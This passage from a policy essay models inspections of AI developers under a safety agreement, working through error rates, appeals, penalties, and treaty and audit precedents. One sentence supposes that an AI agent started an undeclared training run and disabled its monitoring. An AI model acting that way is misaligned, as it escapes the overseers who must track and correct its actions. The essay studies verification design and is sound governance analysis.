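None of these methods can establish whether a safeguard is adequate. A proof could show that Larkfield's filter blocked 98 of 100 dangerous requests, and a reviewer could repeat the test in an enclave. Someone would still have to decide whether 98 was enough and whether those 100 requests were the right ones to test. Signed expert answers, which Chiesa and colleagues consider, would prove what the experts said, but the experts could still be wrong. Recomputation also can't settle a dispute over meaning, such as the one about "in conjunction with" in OpenAI's framework.

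The methods also cannot find a training run that nobody logged. Even if Larkfield provided a perfect proof for each declared job and a reviewer repeated them all, the missing chip-hours would remain unexplained, and Larkfield could have used them to train a secret model. Rerunning the work would help only if Larkfield had hidden the secret run inside a declared job, for example by overstating how many chips the job needed.

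For unlogged runs, a reviewer needs independent evidence, such as readings from power sensors. *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that sensors give only a rough picture of what a data centre is doing. That limits what an inspector can learn but makes developers less afraid of leaking secrets. Another proposal at the workshop was to test the chips' memory. An inspector could, for instance, fill the memory of supposedly idle chips with random numbers and later ask for them back, since memory that holds those numbers cannot also hold a model. This would work only while the chips were idle, so it could not settle a question about last quarter.

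### A trial that would settle the question

Research so far has tested secrecy and dispute resolution separately. The Gemini pilot protected both sides' secrets but had no dispute to resolve. Arun and colleagues resolved disputes with a referee who knew the model's design and data. Neither project involved a training run spread over thousands of chips.

In a convincing trial, a developer would carry out real training on a large cluster at normal speed while keeping sealed records. An independent team would secretly add violations to some of the cases, for instance by editing a log, swapping a model after its safety test or running an undeclared job. It would keep the other cases free of violations but include innocent problems in them, such as a broken cooling system or late paperwork. One group of inspectors would issue findings. A second group, with no contact with the first, would then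 recheck those findings using only the sealed evidence.

Engineers who know the industry would study everything that left the secure room and try to work out the cluster's size, the model's design and the training data. If they succeeded, no developer would accept the procedure, however accurate it was.

The trial would need many cases. If the second group made no wrong accusations in 30 clean cases, the true rate could still be nearly 10%. The trial should also count separately the violations that left no trace in the logs, because a group that does well with edited logs may still miss hidden runs.

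If the second group corrected most of the first group's mistakes within a few weeks and leaked almost nothing, a tribunal or court could decide factual disputes without trusting the original inspectors. If it mostly repeated their mistakes, the developers should spend less on appeals and more on having two independent teams carry out the first inspection.

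## The cost of wrong accusations and missed violations

Any inspection regime will sometimes accuse compliant developers and sometimes miss violations. Appeals make wrong accusations rarer but missed violations more common, because reviewers who clear innocent developers will also clear a few guilty ones. Whether appeals are worthwhile depends on how often each mistake happens, how much harm it does and who bears that harm.

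### Who pays for each mistake

| | Wrong accusation | Missed violation |
|---|---|---|
| Accused developer | Loses weeks of work, customers and perhaps staff | Keeps what it gained by cheating |
| Its rivals | May win some of its business, but may also drop promises that everyone was keeping | Hold back while a competitor pulls ahead |
| The public | Loses the safety commitments if the agreement collapses | Lives with a model that nobody checked |
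| Intermediary | Faces an angry member and possibly a lawsuit | Loses its reputation, but only if someone discovers the violation |

A wrongly accused developer usually knows at once and complains, while the people harmed by a missed violation may never hear of it. An intermediary that judged its work by the complaints it received would therefore probably become more lenient. The law can counteract this. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would put verifiers' licences at risk if they missed inadequate safeguards.

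### Twenty inspections a year

Suppose a fifth developer joins Larkfield and its three rivals, and the intermediary inspects each of them every quarter. That makes 20 inspections a year. Suppose also that 5% of inspections meet a real violation, that inspectors catch 90% of violations, and that they wrongly accuse 5% of the developers that complied. These rates are invented. Over 1,000 inspections, they would produce these results:

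| | Adverse finding | Clean attestation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer violated | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Developer complied | 47.5 | 902.5 | 950 |

Only 45 of the 92.5 adverse findings are right, or about 49%. A rival that reads "noncompliant" should therefore think the accused is slightly more likely to be innocent than guilty. The inspectors wrongly accuse only one innocent developer in 20, but innocent developers outnumber guilty ones by 19 to one, so there are about as many wrong accusations as correct ones, even though the inspectors catch a high share of the guilty.

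Wrong accusations would also be frequent. Each inspection has a 4.75% chance of producing one (95% × 5%), so the chance of a year's 20 inspections producing none is 0.9525^20, or about 38%. At least one developer would face a wrong accusation in the other 62% of years, while a missed violation would happen in only about 10%.

If every accused developer appeals, and reviewers overturn 80% of the wrong findings but also 10% of the right ones, then 9.5 of the 47.5 wrong findings and 40.5 of the 45 right ones survive. A surviving finding is right 81% of the time, but only 40.5 of the 50 violations, also 81%, are still caught. The share of years in which a wrong accusation stands falls from 62% to about 17%, while the share with a missed violation rises from 10% to 17%.

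The appeal clears 38 innocent developers for every 4.5 guilty ones. If the appeal doesn't change how common violations are, it reduces total harm as long as a missed violation is less than about 8.4 times as harmful as a wrong accusation.

A developer that wins its appeal may still have broken the agreement. Reviewers overturn 42.5 findings, and 4.5 of those findings were correct, so about 11% of the developers that win had broken the agreement. That is twice the rate for developers in general. It would be sensible to bring forward the next routine inspection of a developer that wins, which would be little burden to an honest one.

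All this depends heavily on how common violations are:

| Inspections that meet a violation | Findings right before appeal | Findings right after appeal |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 45% |
| 5% | 49% | 81% |
| 20% | 82% | 95% |

If an agreement deters cheating well, most of the accusations it produces will be wrong, because hardly anyone is cheating. Members who see many findings overturned on appeal might mistakenly conclude that the inspectors are careless.

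### When to act on a finding

Members that receive a finding have to decide whether to do something about it. Let P be the probability that the accused broke the agreement, given everything the members know. If they act, they risk punishing an innocent developer, at an expected cost of (1 − P) × C(wrong). If they do nothing, they risk leaving a violation alone, at an expected cost of P × C(missed). Acting is the cheaper choice when

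P × C(missed) > (1 − P) × C(wrong)

which rearranges to

P > C(wrong) / (C(wrong) + C(missed))

If a mistaken response and a missed violation do equal harm, members should act when a finding is more than 50% likely to be right. A finding that is right 49% of the time falls just short of that threshold. A finding that has survived an appeal is right 81% of the time, which justifies a response even if a mistaken response does four times as much harm as a missed violation.

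Under this rule, some positions that sound cautious make inspections pointless. Someone who thinks a missed violation is more than 19 times as bad as a wrong accusation has a threshold below 5%. Since 5% of inspections involve a violation, that person should want to restrict every developer before the inspectors arrive. At a ratio above about 180, they should want to restrict a developer even after a clean attestation.

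Responses to a suspected violation can vary in severity, and milder ones need less certainty. Baker and colleagues list several options for a verifier with ambiguous evidence, from mildest to most severe. It can ask for clarification, then investigate a particular facility or team more intensively, then demand more intrusive access than the agreement normally allows. In extreme cases, it can ask the accused to switch off some or all of its computing clusters during the investigation. The agreement's members can also impose part of a penalty, or impose it with some probability, so that a developer cannot commit a serious violation through a series of ambiguous ones.

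Suppose that each response would prevent a loss of 10 if the accused is guilty. With some invented costs for responding to an innocent developer, the thresholds are:

| Response | Cost if the accused complied | Act when P exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for clarification | 0.1 | 1% |
| Investigate one facility | 1 | 9% |
| Switch off the clusters | 10 | 50% |
| Expel the developer | 40 | 80% |

On these figures, the first finding against Larkfield would justify an investigation but not a shutdown. A finding upheld on appeal would be just strong enough to justify expulsion.

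Members can use such a scale only if they know P, which they can't learn from the word "noncompliant" alone. Baker and colleagues prefer tests that output only yes or no, since longer answers can leak secrets, but they also note that any conclusion about compliance is a probability. The intermediary could attach a rough probability to each attestation. An attestation of "noncompliant, about 80% likely" would help Larkfield's rivals decide what to do next while revealing almost nothing about its cluster.

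### How large the penalty must be

Wrong accusations also weaken deterrence, because a developer that expects punishment whether or not it cheats has less reason to comply. The calculation based on Iklé's argument omits this effect and needs to be extended to include it.

Let g be what a developer gains from a violation between two inspections, and L the whole loss that a penalty causes it, including the loss of any head start. Let d be the chance that a violator ends up with the penalty, and a the chance that a developer that complied does. A violator expects g − dL, and a complier expects −aL. Complying is the better choice when

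−aL > g − dL

so the penalty has to exceed

L = g / (d − a)

If the gain is 10 and there is no appeal, d is 0.90, a is 0.05, and L is 11.8. With the appeal, d falls to 0.81, a falls to 0.01 (a fifth of 5%), and L rises to 12.5. The agreement then needs a slightly harsher penalty, but an honest developer's expected loss per inspection, a × L, falls from 0.59 to 0.125. Over a year of four inspections, the expected loss falls from about 2.4 to 0.5.

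The expected loss also equals g / (d/a − 1), so for a given gain it depends only on d/a, which is how many times likelier a guilty developer is to be punished than an innocent one. The appeal raises that ratio from 18 to 81. An appeal helps honest developers whenever reviewers overturn a larger share of wrong findings than of right ones, provided the members can raise the penalty to match.

Members may be unable to impose a large enough penalty. Deterring cheating takes a penalty of 11.8 without an appeal and 12.5 with one, so if the harshest penalty anyone would really impose is 12, the inspections deter cheating only if there is no appeal. That gap is narrow, but if lenient reviewers overturned 40% of correct findings, the penalty would have to reach about 19. The gain from cheating may also be far larger than members assume. Scher and Thiergart plan for states that see enough benefit in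 breaking an agreement to spend billions of dollars evading verification. A developer that expected a secret model to win it the whole market might accept almost any penalty its rivals could impose.

More frequent inspections would allow smaller penalties. If the intermediary inspected monthly and a violation's gain grew steadily with time, a developer could gain only 3.3 between visits, and a penalty of about 4.2 would deter the violation. An honest developer's expected yearly loss would stay at 0.5, because it would face three times as many wrong accusations with penalties a third as large. This assumes that inspectors could work three times as often without making more mistakes per visit.

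If interim restrictions make an accused developer lose 2 during the appeal, even when it wins, an honest developer's average loss per inspection rises by 0.1, from 0.125 to 0.225.

### When the second check repeats the mistake

The 80% figure assumes that reviewers can recognize the inspectors' mistakes, but Baker and colleagues describe a source of false alarms that might mislead both groups. Chips never reach their theoretical maximum performance, and training runs commonly reach about half of it. To estimate how much work a cluster could have done, a verifier has to assume some level of efficiency. It will prefer a high one, because a low one would leave room to hide a secret run. An honest developer whose chips ran less efficiently than that could not account for the difference between the estimate and the work its chips actually did.

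For example, if the inspectors assumed 50% efficiency and a developer achieved 45%, a tenth of the expected work would appear to be missing even if the developer had hidden nothing. Larkfield's gap is about that size. A reviewer who started from the same assumption would confirm the finding. Baker and colleagues suggest assuming an efficiency that developers can achieve in practice, and helping them to reach it.

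If mistakes of this kind cause half of all wrong findings and reviewers never notice them, then reviewers who overturn 80% of the other wrong findings would overturn only 40% of the total. The table compares this case with the earlier ones and with a reviewer who cannot tell right findings from wrong ones and overturns a tenth of each.

| | Surviving findings that are right | Penalty needed | Honest developer's expected loss per inspection |
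|---|---|---|---|
| No appeal | 49% | 11.8 | 0.59 |
| Reviewers overturn 80% of wrong findings | 81% | 12.5 | 0.125 |
| Reviewers overturn 40% of wrong findings | 59% | 12.8 | 0.38 |
| Reviewers overturn 10% of wrong findings | 49% | 13.1 | 0.59 |

The appeal in the bottom row takes time and frees some violators without helping honest developers. Different evidence helps more than a more senior reviewer. A second team with the same error rates as the first would do better than any appeal in the table if it used different evidence and made its mistakes independently. If the members acted only when both teams accused a developer, they would still catch 81% of violations, and about 94% of their findings would be right.

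### Green and Porter's price wars

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, modelled a cartel that has to punish on unreliable evidence. Its members agree to produce less to keep the price high, but none can see how much the others produce. They see only the market price, which falls when a member cheats by producing more, but also when customers happen to buy less. According to Clarke (1983), George Stigler had already pointed out in 1964 that apparent cheating might just be an unusual observation.

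The cartel in the model protects itself with a simple rule:

1. Each member produces the agreed quantity as long as the price stays above a trigger level.
2. If the price falls below that level, every member produces as much as it would in open competition, for a fixed number of periods.
3. Then they all return to the agreed quantity.

If these price wars are costly enough, no member has a reason to cheat, so only drops in demand start them. The members can work this out, and they know they are punishing each other even though no one cheated. They have to continue anyway, because cheating would become profitable if they started to forgive low prices.

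An agreement in which any adverse finding released every developer from its promises would behave the same way. Even if all five developers always complied, wrong accusations would suspend the agreement in about 64% of years, with the first suspension coming after 13 months on average. The appeal would reduce this to 18% of years, with the first suspension coming after about five years on average.

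The intermediary gives developers two advantages over the cartel. Its finding names a developer, so the others can penalise that one and keep their own promises, whereas a low price does not show who caused it. An appeal also lets developers forgive the accused if it presents evidence that a violator would find hard to produce, such as Larkfield's electricity readings. Members of the cartel can't safely forgive anyone, because a cheat would offer the same excuse as everybody else.

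Pearce, quoted in *Green Porter model and APS1986* (2010), explains that milder punishment for a wider range of results is generally inefficient because it distinguishes good behaviour from bad less well. The penalty formula supports the same conclusion. Suppose inspectors accuse a developer on any suspicion, catching 95% of violations and wrongly accusing 15% of compliers. The penalty needed is 12.5, and an honest developer loses almost 1.9 per inspection on average. If inspectors accuse only on strong evidence, catching 60% of violations and wrongly accusing 0.5% of compliers, the penalty needed rises to 16.8, but the honest developer's expected loss falls to 0.08.

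This favors few, severe penalties over routine use of the partial ones Baker and colleagues propose. The argument holds only if members would actually impose the severe penalty. A developer that cheated anyway would also escape the penalty 40% of the time, which is a poor standard when one violation could be catastrophic.

### Appeals that the guilty avoid

The example assumes that every accused developer appeals, but a guilty one has less to gain from appealing. *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (Shavell, 1995) bases its argument for appeals on this difference. Litigants often know whether a decision against them was wrong, so when they choose whether to appeal, the higher tribunal reviews only the cases where a mistake is more likely. This can be a better use of money than improving every trial. In the example, there are 20 inspections of the five developers to improve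 each year, but fewer than two findings to review.

With a penalty of 12.5, a wrongly accused developer has an 80% chance of escaping it by appealing, so an appeal is worth 10. A guilty developer has a 10% chance, so an appeal is worth 1.25. If an appeal cost 2, only the wrongly accused would have a reason to file one. Reviewers would still clear 38 of the 47.5 wrongly accused developers but no guilty ones, so 90% of violations would still be caught, and about 83% of the surviving findings would be right.

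The 2 could be a deposit that a developer gets back if it wins its appeal. A guilty developer would still not appeal, since it would lose the deposit nine times in ten. The penalty needed would fall to about 11.3, which is less than would be needed with no appeals at all. An honest developer's expected loss would be about 0.13, almost as low as with free appeals. The deposit has to be large, at a fifth of what a violation is worth, because a filing fee of a few thousand dollars would not deter a guilty developer from appealing.

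In *A Comment on The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, Edward Schwartz challenged the idea that only deserving litigants would appeal, because of what judges may infer from an appeal. If only innocent developers appealed, a reviewer who knew this could clear them all without reading the evidence, and guilty developers would then start to appeal too. Shavell (1996), in *Reply to a Comment on The Appeals Process*, did not think this was a problem for his model, in which appeal judges rely on what happened at the trial and draw no conclusion from the fact that someone appealed. The developers could include the same rule in their agreement by requiring reviewers to justify each decision from the evidence file.

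Two other difficulties are more serious for AI developers. First, a guilty developer may appeal only to gain time if no interim restriction applies. Second, Shavell's argument works only if the accused knows whether it complied. Larkfield's managers might not know if an AI agent had started the run and disabled the monitoring. In a dispute over what a clause means or how to score a test, both sides may sincerely expect to win, so the deposit would deter hardly anyone from appealing.

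The prospect of an appeal can also improve the first decision. Shavell (2006) argues in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* that adjudicators who can foresee an appeal will want to decide in a way that prevents it, so the threat helps even when nobody files. An inspector who expected a reviewer to ask for the electricity readings would probably ask for them first. But inspectors might also take less care if they counted on reviewers to catch their mistakes.

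*On the Design of the Appeals Process* (Shavell, 2010) uses a simple model to sort cases by how likely an appeal is to succeed at the outset. Hopeless cases should get no appeal, middling ones should get a short preliminary review to decide whether to hear them, and the most promising should go straight to a full hearing. For instance, Larkfield could earn a full hearing by producing repair tickets that it had sealed before the inspection. If it had only unsealed tickets, a reviewer could first take a day to decide whether any other record might confirm them.

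### How often auditors' warnings are wrong

Inspection of AI developers has no track record, but company auditing has a long one. An auditor must issue a "going-concern warning" to investors if there is serious doubt that a company can keep paying its debts over roughly the next year. Bankruptcies are public, so researchers have been able to measure how often auditors warned about companies that survived and how often they failed to warn about companies that went bankrupt.

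*Accountability under pressure* (Bosman, 2025) examined 572 bankruptcies between 2012 and 2020 among Dutch organisations that needed an audit, and compared them with national counts of auditors' warnings. *Are going-concern issues disclosed in audit reports associated with subsequent bankruptcy?* (2020) followed American companies that received a warning for the first time. *Auditor Expertise and Bank Failure* (2025) covered 414 American banks. *Reward for failure*, by Brackley, Jabbour and colleagues, examined the last audit reports of the 250 largest listed companies that collapsed in Britain between 2010 and 2022.

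| Study | Warnings that no bankruptcy followed | Bankruptcies that no warning preceded |
|---|---|---|
| Bosman, Netherlands | 99% of 2,716 warnings (2012–2018) within 12 months of the balance-sheet date, 92% within 36 months | 63% (39 of 62 opinions for the final year) |
| *Are going-concern issues disclosed in audit reports associated with subsequent bankruptcy?*, United States | 83% of 2,921 warnings (1999–2015) within a year | Not measured |
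| *Auditor Expertise and Bank Failure*, United States | 65% within 12 months (2002–2023) | 90% |
| Brackley and colleagues, United Kingdom | Not measured | About 75% of 250 collapses (2010–2022) |

The American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI) quotes an older estimate that is more favorable to auditors, but even by that estimate, 40–50% of companies filing for bankruptcy since 1988 had received no warning.

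Most warnings that were not followed by bankruptcy were probably not mistakes. The warning means that a company might fail, and some companies survive because the warning pushes them to find new money. The Dutch figure of 99% is also harsher than it looks, because Bosman counts the 12 months from the balance-sheet date. Companies that filed accounts for their final year took an average of 295 days to file them, so most of the 12 months had passed before anyone could read the warning.

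The missed bankruptcies are harder to excuse. Although some companies collapse because of events no auditor could foresee, 39 companies in the British sample reported a loss and owed more than they owned, and auditors warned about only 20 of them. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, replied that the research neglected company directors' role in failures and the government's decision to halt audit reforms.

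Bosman's data also show that an error rate depends heavily on its denominator. The 39 missed bankruptcies are 63% of the opinions filed for companies' last year before bankruptcy, but only 0.03% of all opinions without a warning. Similarly, the intermediary in the invented example misses 10% of violations but could truthfully advertise that more than 99% of its clean attestations are right. Members should insist on seeing the share of violations missed, because the accuracy rate for clean attestations looks good whenever violations are rare.

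Real auditors miss far more than the hypothetical inspectors do. If inspectors caught only 10% of violations, as auditors did with failing banks, the penalty would have to be around 100, ten times the gain from cheating, even if inspectors never accused an innocent developer. The comparison is imperfect because auditors have to predict whether a bank will fail, while inspectors have to establish what has already happened, which should be easier. It still suggests that a 90% catch rate is optimistic for inspectors paid by the companies they inspect.

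Local knowledge seems to help auditors. *Auditor Expertise and Bank Failure* found that auditors who specialised in banks within one state gave fewer false warnings and missed fewer failures, while national specialists and larger auditors mainly missed fewer failures. The AFM, the Dutch regulator, reported in its *Exploratory study on addressing going concern in statutory audits* (2025) that auditors have been warning about more of the companies that later go bankrupt. For AI developers, these findings suggest that better inspectors can reduce one kind of mistake without making the other more common.

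### Which mistake to fear more

Brackley and colleagues argue that auditors should warn readily, because an unnecessary warning does less harm than false reassurance. Bosman also gives priority to missed bankruptcies, since they cause unexpected losses. He doubts that warnings cause bankruptcies on a large scale by scaring off lenders, as 92% of the Dutch warnings were not followed by bankruptcy within three years. Still, a company that survives a wrong warning may pay more for its loans.

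A missed violation can do more harm in AI than in accounting. When a company goes bankrupt, its creditors' losses are limited, but a developer that secretly trains a dangerous model could cause irreversible harm. A missed violation may also go on for years. Four independent inspections would almost certainly catch a year-long violation, but if Larkfield had rented chips abroad, each inspection would miss them for the same reason.

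People who worry more about wrong accusations can first point out that the example has more than nine of them for every missed violation. Frequent false alarms also teach people to ignore alarms, so a regime that accuses too easily ends up ignoring violations its inspectors caught. Baker and colleagues assessed verification methods partly by their false alarm rates, because they expect these rates to affect whether the parties accept the methods.

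The weight given to each kind of error should depend on the response. When a finding leads only to a closer look, missed violations deserve more weight, because a mistaken investigation does little harm. When a finding would expel a developer or release the others from their promises, a wrong accusation can destroy the agreement, so the members should wait for the appeal. If a model could cause a catastrophe within days, however, they should restrict its use at once.

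Inspectors' incentives need the same care. Brackley and colleagues found that British regulators' fines for poor audits between 2015 and 2022 averaged 0.16% of the largest firms' revenue, which they consider too little to change behaviour. Bloomberg Law's *UK Groups Warn Axing Audit Reform Risks More Corporate Collapses* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the British government dropped audit reforms it had promised since 2018, because they would cost companies too much. An intermediary's members would also be tempted to save on inspections, since they would pay for better ones immediately and might never learn what those inspections had caught.

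### Data that would settle it

Some of this disagreement is about facts that developers could measure. The rate of wrong accusations matters most and is hard to learn from experience. Suppose an independent team gave inspectors 100 test cases in which the developer had complied, and the inspectors wrongly reported a violation in five. The true rate could plausibly be from about 1.6% to 11%. With the other figures unchanged, a finding of noncompliance would be right about 74% of the time at the low end of that range and 30% at the high end. Inspecting five developers quarterly would take five years to produce 100 cases, and nobody would know for certain which developers had complied. A trial with planted violations, like the one that could test methods of rechecking, would be much faster.

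Such a trial would also help to reveal how common real violations are. If f is the share of inspections that end in an adverse finding before any appeal, d the share of violations that inspectors catch and a the share of compliers they accuse, then the share of inspections that meet a violation is

(f − a) / (d − a)

In the example, the estimated share of inspections that involved a violation is (0.0925 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 5%. But if inspectors wrongly accused 9% of compliant developers rather than 5%, the same number of findings would imply a share of only 0.3%. An intermediary that underestimated its rate of false accusations could therefore report widespread cheating when almost all developers were honest.

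The intermediary could record how many weeks of work each wrongly accused developer lost. But nobody can measure the harm from a catastrophe that has not happened, so people will keep disagreeing about C(missed), though they can sometimes still agree about the appeal. On the example's figures, someone who thinks a missed violation is twice as bad as a wrong accusation and someone who thinks it is eight times as bad should both want the appeal. Someone who puts the ratio at 20 should oppose a free appeal for everyone, but might accept one with a deposit large enough to deter guilty developers.

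## How the process affects developers' willingness to join

The five developers in the example had already signed, but a real developer can refuse to sign, keep its secrets and train whatever it likes. The dispute procedure therefore also matters for persuading developers to join.

One prediction is that strong protections for the accused encourage developers to join. A company that intends to keep its promises may still fear a wrong accusation, and it would be more willing to sign if it could answer the evidence before a reviewer who was not involved in the original verdict. The opposing prediction is that such protections attract the developers that expect to need them. Customers and competitors could then no longer infer from a company's membership that it keeps its promises, and careful developers would have little reason to join.

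### The joining decision

By joining, a developer gets restraint from its rivals and perhaps more trust from customers, investors and officials. Let B be the yearly value of these benefits, after subtracting what it costs to keep the promises. Let W, S and T be the yearly losses it expects from wrong accusations, leaked secrets and delay. It gains by joining when

B > W + S + T

W and T come from the earlier example, on a scale where a violation is worth 10 to the violator. Suppose also that leaks do 1 unit of harm a year on average, or 1.2 with an appeal, because more people read the file.

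| Honest developer's expected yearly loss | No appeal | Appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong accusations | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| Leaked secrets | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Restrictions during appeals | 0 | 0.4 |
| Total | 3.4 | 2.1 |

A developer that values membership at 3 would join only if it could appeal, even if it never intended to cheat. An inspector could still misread its logs and report it noncompliant.

Adding an appeal without raising the penalty can help a developer that plans to cheat more than twice as much as an honest one. If we ignore leaks and delay, a developer that commits a violation before every inspection loses about 2.4 a year on average when there is no appeal and the penalty is 11.8, the same as an honest developer. If the members add an appeal but keep that penalty, the honest developer loses only 0.5, while the cheat gains nearly 2. If they also raise the penalty to 12.5, both lose 0.5,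 so cheating has no advantage over complying.

Either prediction could therefore come true, depending on whether the members adjust the penalty and would really impose it. If eight of ten developers intend to comply and all ten join, a customer still knows only that each is 80% likely to be honest, as was true before anyone signed.

It also matters which protections the members offer, because some are much more useful to a violator than others.

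| Protection | Use to an honest developer | Use to a violator |
|---|---|---|
| Recheck of sealed power readings | Clears it | Little, since the readings confirm the violation |
| Right to remove figures from a report | Keeps its secrets | Keeps its secrets and hides the evidence |
| Right to refuse an inspection | Avoids disruption | Avoids detection |
| Right to choose the next inspector | Escapes a careless one | Finds a lenient one |
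| Right to leave at once | Escapes an unfair process | Escapes the penalty |

### The biological weapons protocol

Governments and the drug industry argued over such protections for years in talks on biological weapons. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention had no formal verification system and, as Ward (2004) explains, relied on its members to police themselves. Revelations about Iraqi and Soviet weapons programmes built support for a stronger system. From 1995 the members negotiated a protocol that, in the Arms Control Association's summary, combined declarations of relevant sites, visits to them and investigations of suspected violations. In March 2001 the chair, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, proposed a 210-page compromise text (Rissanen, 2001, *Hurdles Cleared, Obstacles Remaining*).

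The American drug industry, through its trade association PhRMA, objected mainly to routine visits to plants that nobody suspected. It could accept an investigation of a specific suspicion under strict limits. A drug company's microbial strains and production methods are among its most valuable secrets. Its plants also use much of the same equipment as a weapons plant, so companies feared that an innocent site might look guilty and that news of the suspicion alone would hurt them.

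Negotiators also disagreed over whether members should vote to start an investigation or to stop one. One option in the draft copied the chemical treaty, under which three quarters of the council must vote to stop an inspection. Another required three quarters to vote in favour before an investigation could begin. In a council of 41, any 11 members could guarantee an investigation under the first rule and prevent one under the second. Supporters of the first rule wanted to be sure that a genuine suspicion led to an investigation, while the United States and others wanted protection from frivolous accusations. Tóth's text provided some protection by letting investigators enter a suspected facility only if a majority of the council members voting approved.

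The concession did not persuade the United States to join. In July 2001 its negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the text "even with changes". According to the Acronym Institute, he argued that the protocol would not make it easier to check members' compliance and would do little to discourage a government that wanted such weapons. Wasil and colleagues emphasise American concern about proprietary information. Dando and Whitby (2025) quote a later reflection that a protocol "was never a priority objective" for senior leaders in the US executive branch. If that is right, B was so small that even generous protections would not have changed the US decision.

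Six weeks after the rejection, the *New York Times* reported that American agencies had been running secret biodefence projects, including a small germ plant built from commercially available equipment. Officials said the work was lawful. Such projects gave a government an honest reason to keep inspectors out, but a government with an illegal programme would have raised the same objections. If Larkfield refused to sign without a veto over what the intermediary published, its rivals would similarly struggle to tell whether it wanted to protect legitimate secrets or hide noncompliance.

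### The Senate's conditions on the chemical treaty

The United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention on terms that limited what inspectors could do. The Senate approved the treaty in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, with 28 conditions. One condition required samples to stay on American territory. Another required a search warrant, based on probable cause, for a challenge inspection of a site whose owner refused consent. The 1998 law implementing the treaty repeated the rule on samples and let the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, although the treaty gives an accused state no right to refuse a challenge inspection.

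No state has publicly requested a challenge inspection, so these exemptions have had little chance to do visible damage. They still weaken the threat of such an inspection. If inspectors found a suspicious chemical in the United States, only American laboratories could confirm the result. Other governments can cite the American precedent when they want the same treatment.

The delay had a more immediate drawback. Congress took 18 months to pass the implementing law, and inspections of American chemical companies began only in May 2000, three years after the treaty took effect. By then inspectors had been visiting those companies' foreign competitors for years.

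In return, the treaty gained the country with the world's second-largest declared stockpile, and that country finished destroying it in 2023. This is the best historical case for the first prediction, since a wary member got its protections, joined and carried out its main promise. The conditions may have been decisive, since eight fewer votes would have defeated the treaty, but nobody can prove it. The Senate struck out five other proposed conditions, one of which would have kept the United States out until Russia joined. Russia ratified the treaty that November.

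### Responsible Care

Responsible Care, a voluntary programme of the American chemical industry, provides much better data on who joins. The Chemical Manufacturers Association created it in 1989, after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes of practice. Members assessed their own progress, and the programme did not require outside checks. The association could expel companies that persistently fell short, but it expelled none in the programme's first decade.

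King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's reported emissions by toxicity and compared the total with what they would expect from a plant of that size in that line of business. Companies were more likely to be members if they polluted more than expected, were in dirtier lines of business, were large, or were well known.

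Members then reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, but that test relied on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. Those that joined were similar to existing members, so there is no sign that polluters rushed to join once the programme was running.

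King and Lenox conclude that some companies joined to disguise poor performance. Lenox (2004) adds in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails. A poor performer can therefore keep what it saves while other companies share the blame. But the pattern also has more innocent explanations. Dirty companies may have joined because they had the most to learn, or members may have reported their emissions more carefully and so appeared dirtier.

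In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger looked at each company's other plants to separate the programme's effect from differences in the kind of company that joined. If regulators force a company to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining becomes cheaper, but the clean-up does not directly reduce pollution at the company's plant in Louisiana. Their final estimate, published in 2013, was that members' plants emitted 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so membership offset roughly four years of that decline.

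The evidence on accidents is more favourable, perhaps because an accident is harder to hide than a gradual rise in emissions. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) examined 2,963 plants, and *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) lists it among studies in which members improved. Members also gained some protection from each other's failures. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King) found that one company's accident did less harm to other chemical companies after the programme began.

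The association made outside certification compulsory from 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants before and after the change and found no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li and colleagues) found no statistically significant average effect on accidents at 1,136 plants.

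Part of the reason may be that the codes, as King and Lenox describe them, specified which management practices companies should adopt but let them set their own targets. A certifier could confirm that a plant had a pollution programme without checking whether pollution had fallen. An intermediary that checked only whether Larkfield had a policy on large training runs would make the same mistake.

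Evidence from Responsible Care supports the fear that companies join to deflect criticism, but it cannot be used to show that appeals attract them. For most of the years these studies cover, members had a valuable label with very little risk of losing it, and they faced no outside findings that they could have appealed.

### Changing auditors after a bad opinion

A company may try to replace an inspector who can make adverse findings. Chow and Rice found in 1982 that American companies changed auditors more often after a qualified opinion, in which the auditor approves the accounts only with reservations. But companies that switched were no more likely than the others to get a clean opinion the next year. Several later studies agreed, so shopping for opinions seemed not to work.

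In 2000 Clive Lennox, an accounting researcher, pointed out a flaw in that comparison. A company in trouble is more likely both to change auditors and to deserve a bad opinion, so it may get no better opinions than other companies and still have gained from the change. Using British data, he estimated which opinion each company would have received if it had made the opposite choice about changing auditors. The companies would have received bad opinions more often, which suggests that they kept or changed auditors according to which one would be more lenient.

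The members of an AI agreement can largely prevent this by appointing the intermediary together. If they let several intermediaries compete, they could copy a rule from shipping. Shipowners used to avoid expensive repairs by moving to another classification society, one of the private bodies that certify ships as sound. The leading societies now require the new society to get the ship's record from the old one and check that the owner has made any overdue repairs before it issues a certificate. A new intermediary should have to resolve any open finding before it could attest that Larkfield complied.

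### Leaving after an adverse finding

A developer that can leave at any time will never accept a penalty larger than what it would lose by leaving. If Larkfield could leave at a loss of 4, a penalty of 12.5 would deter it no more than a penalty of 4, and it would again gain by cheating.

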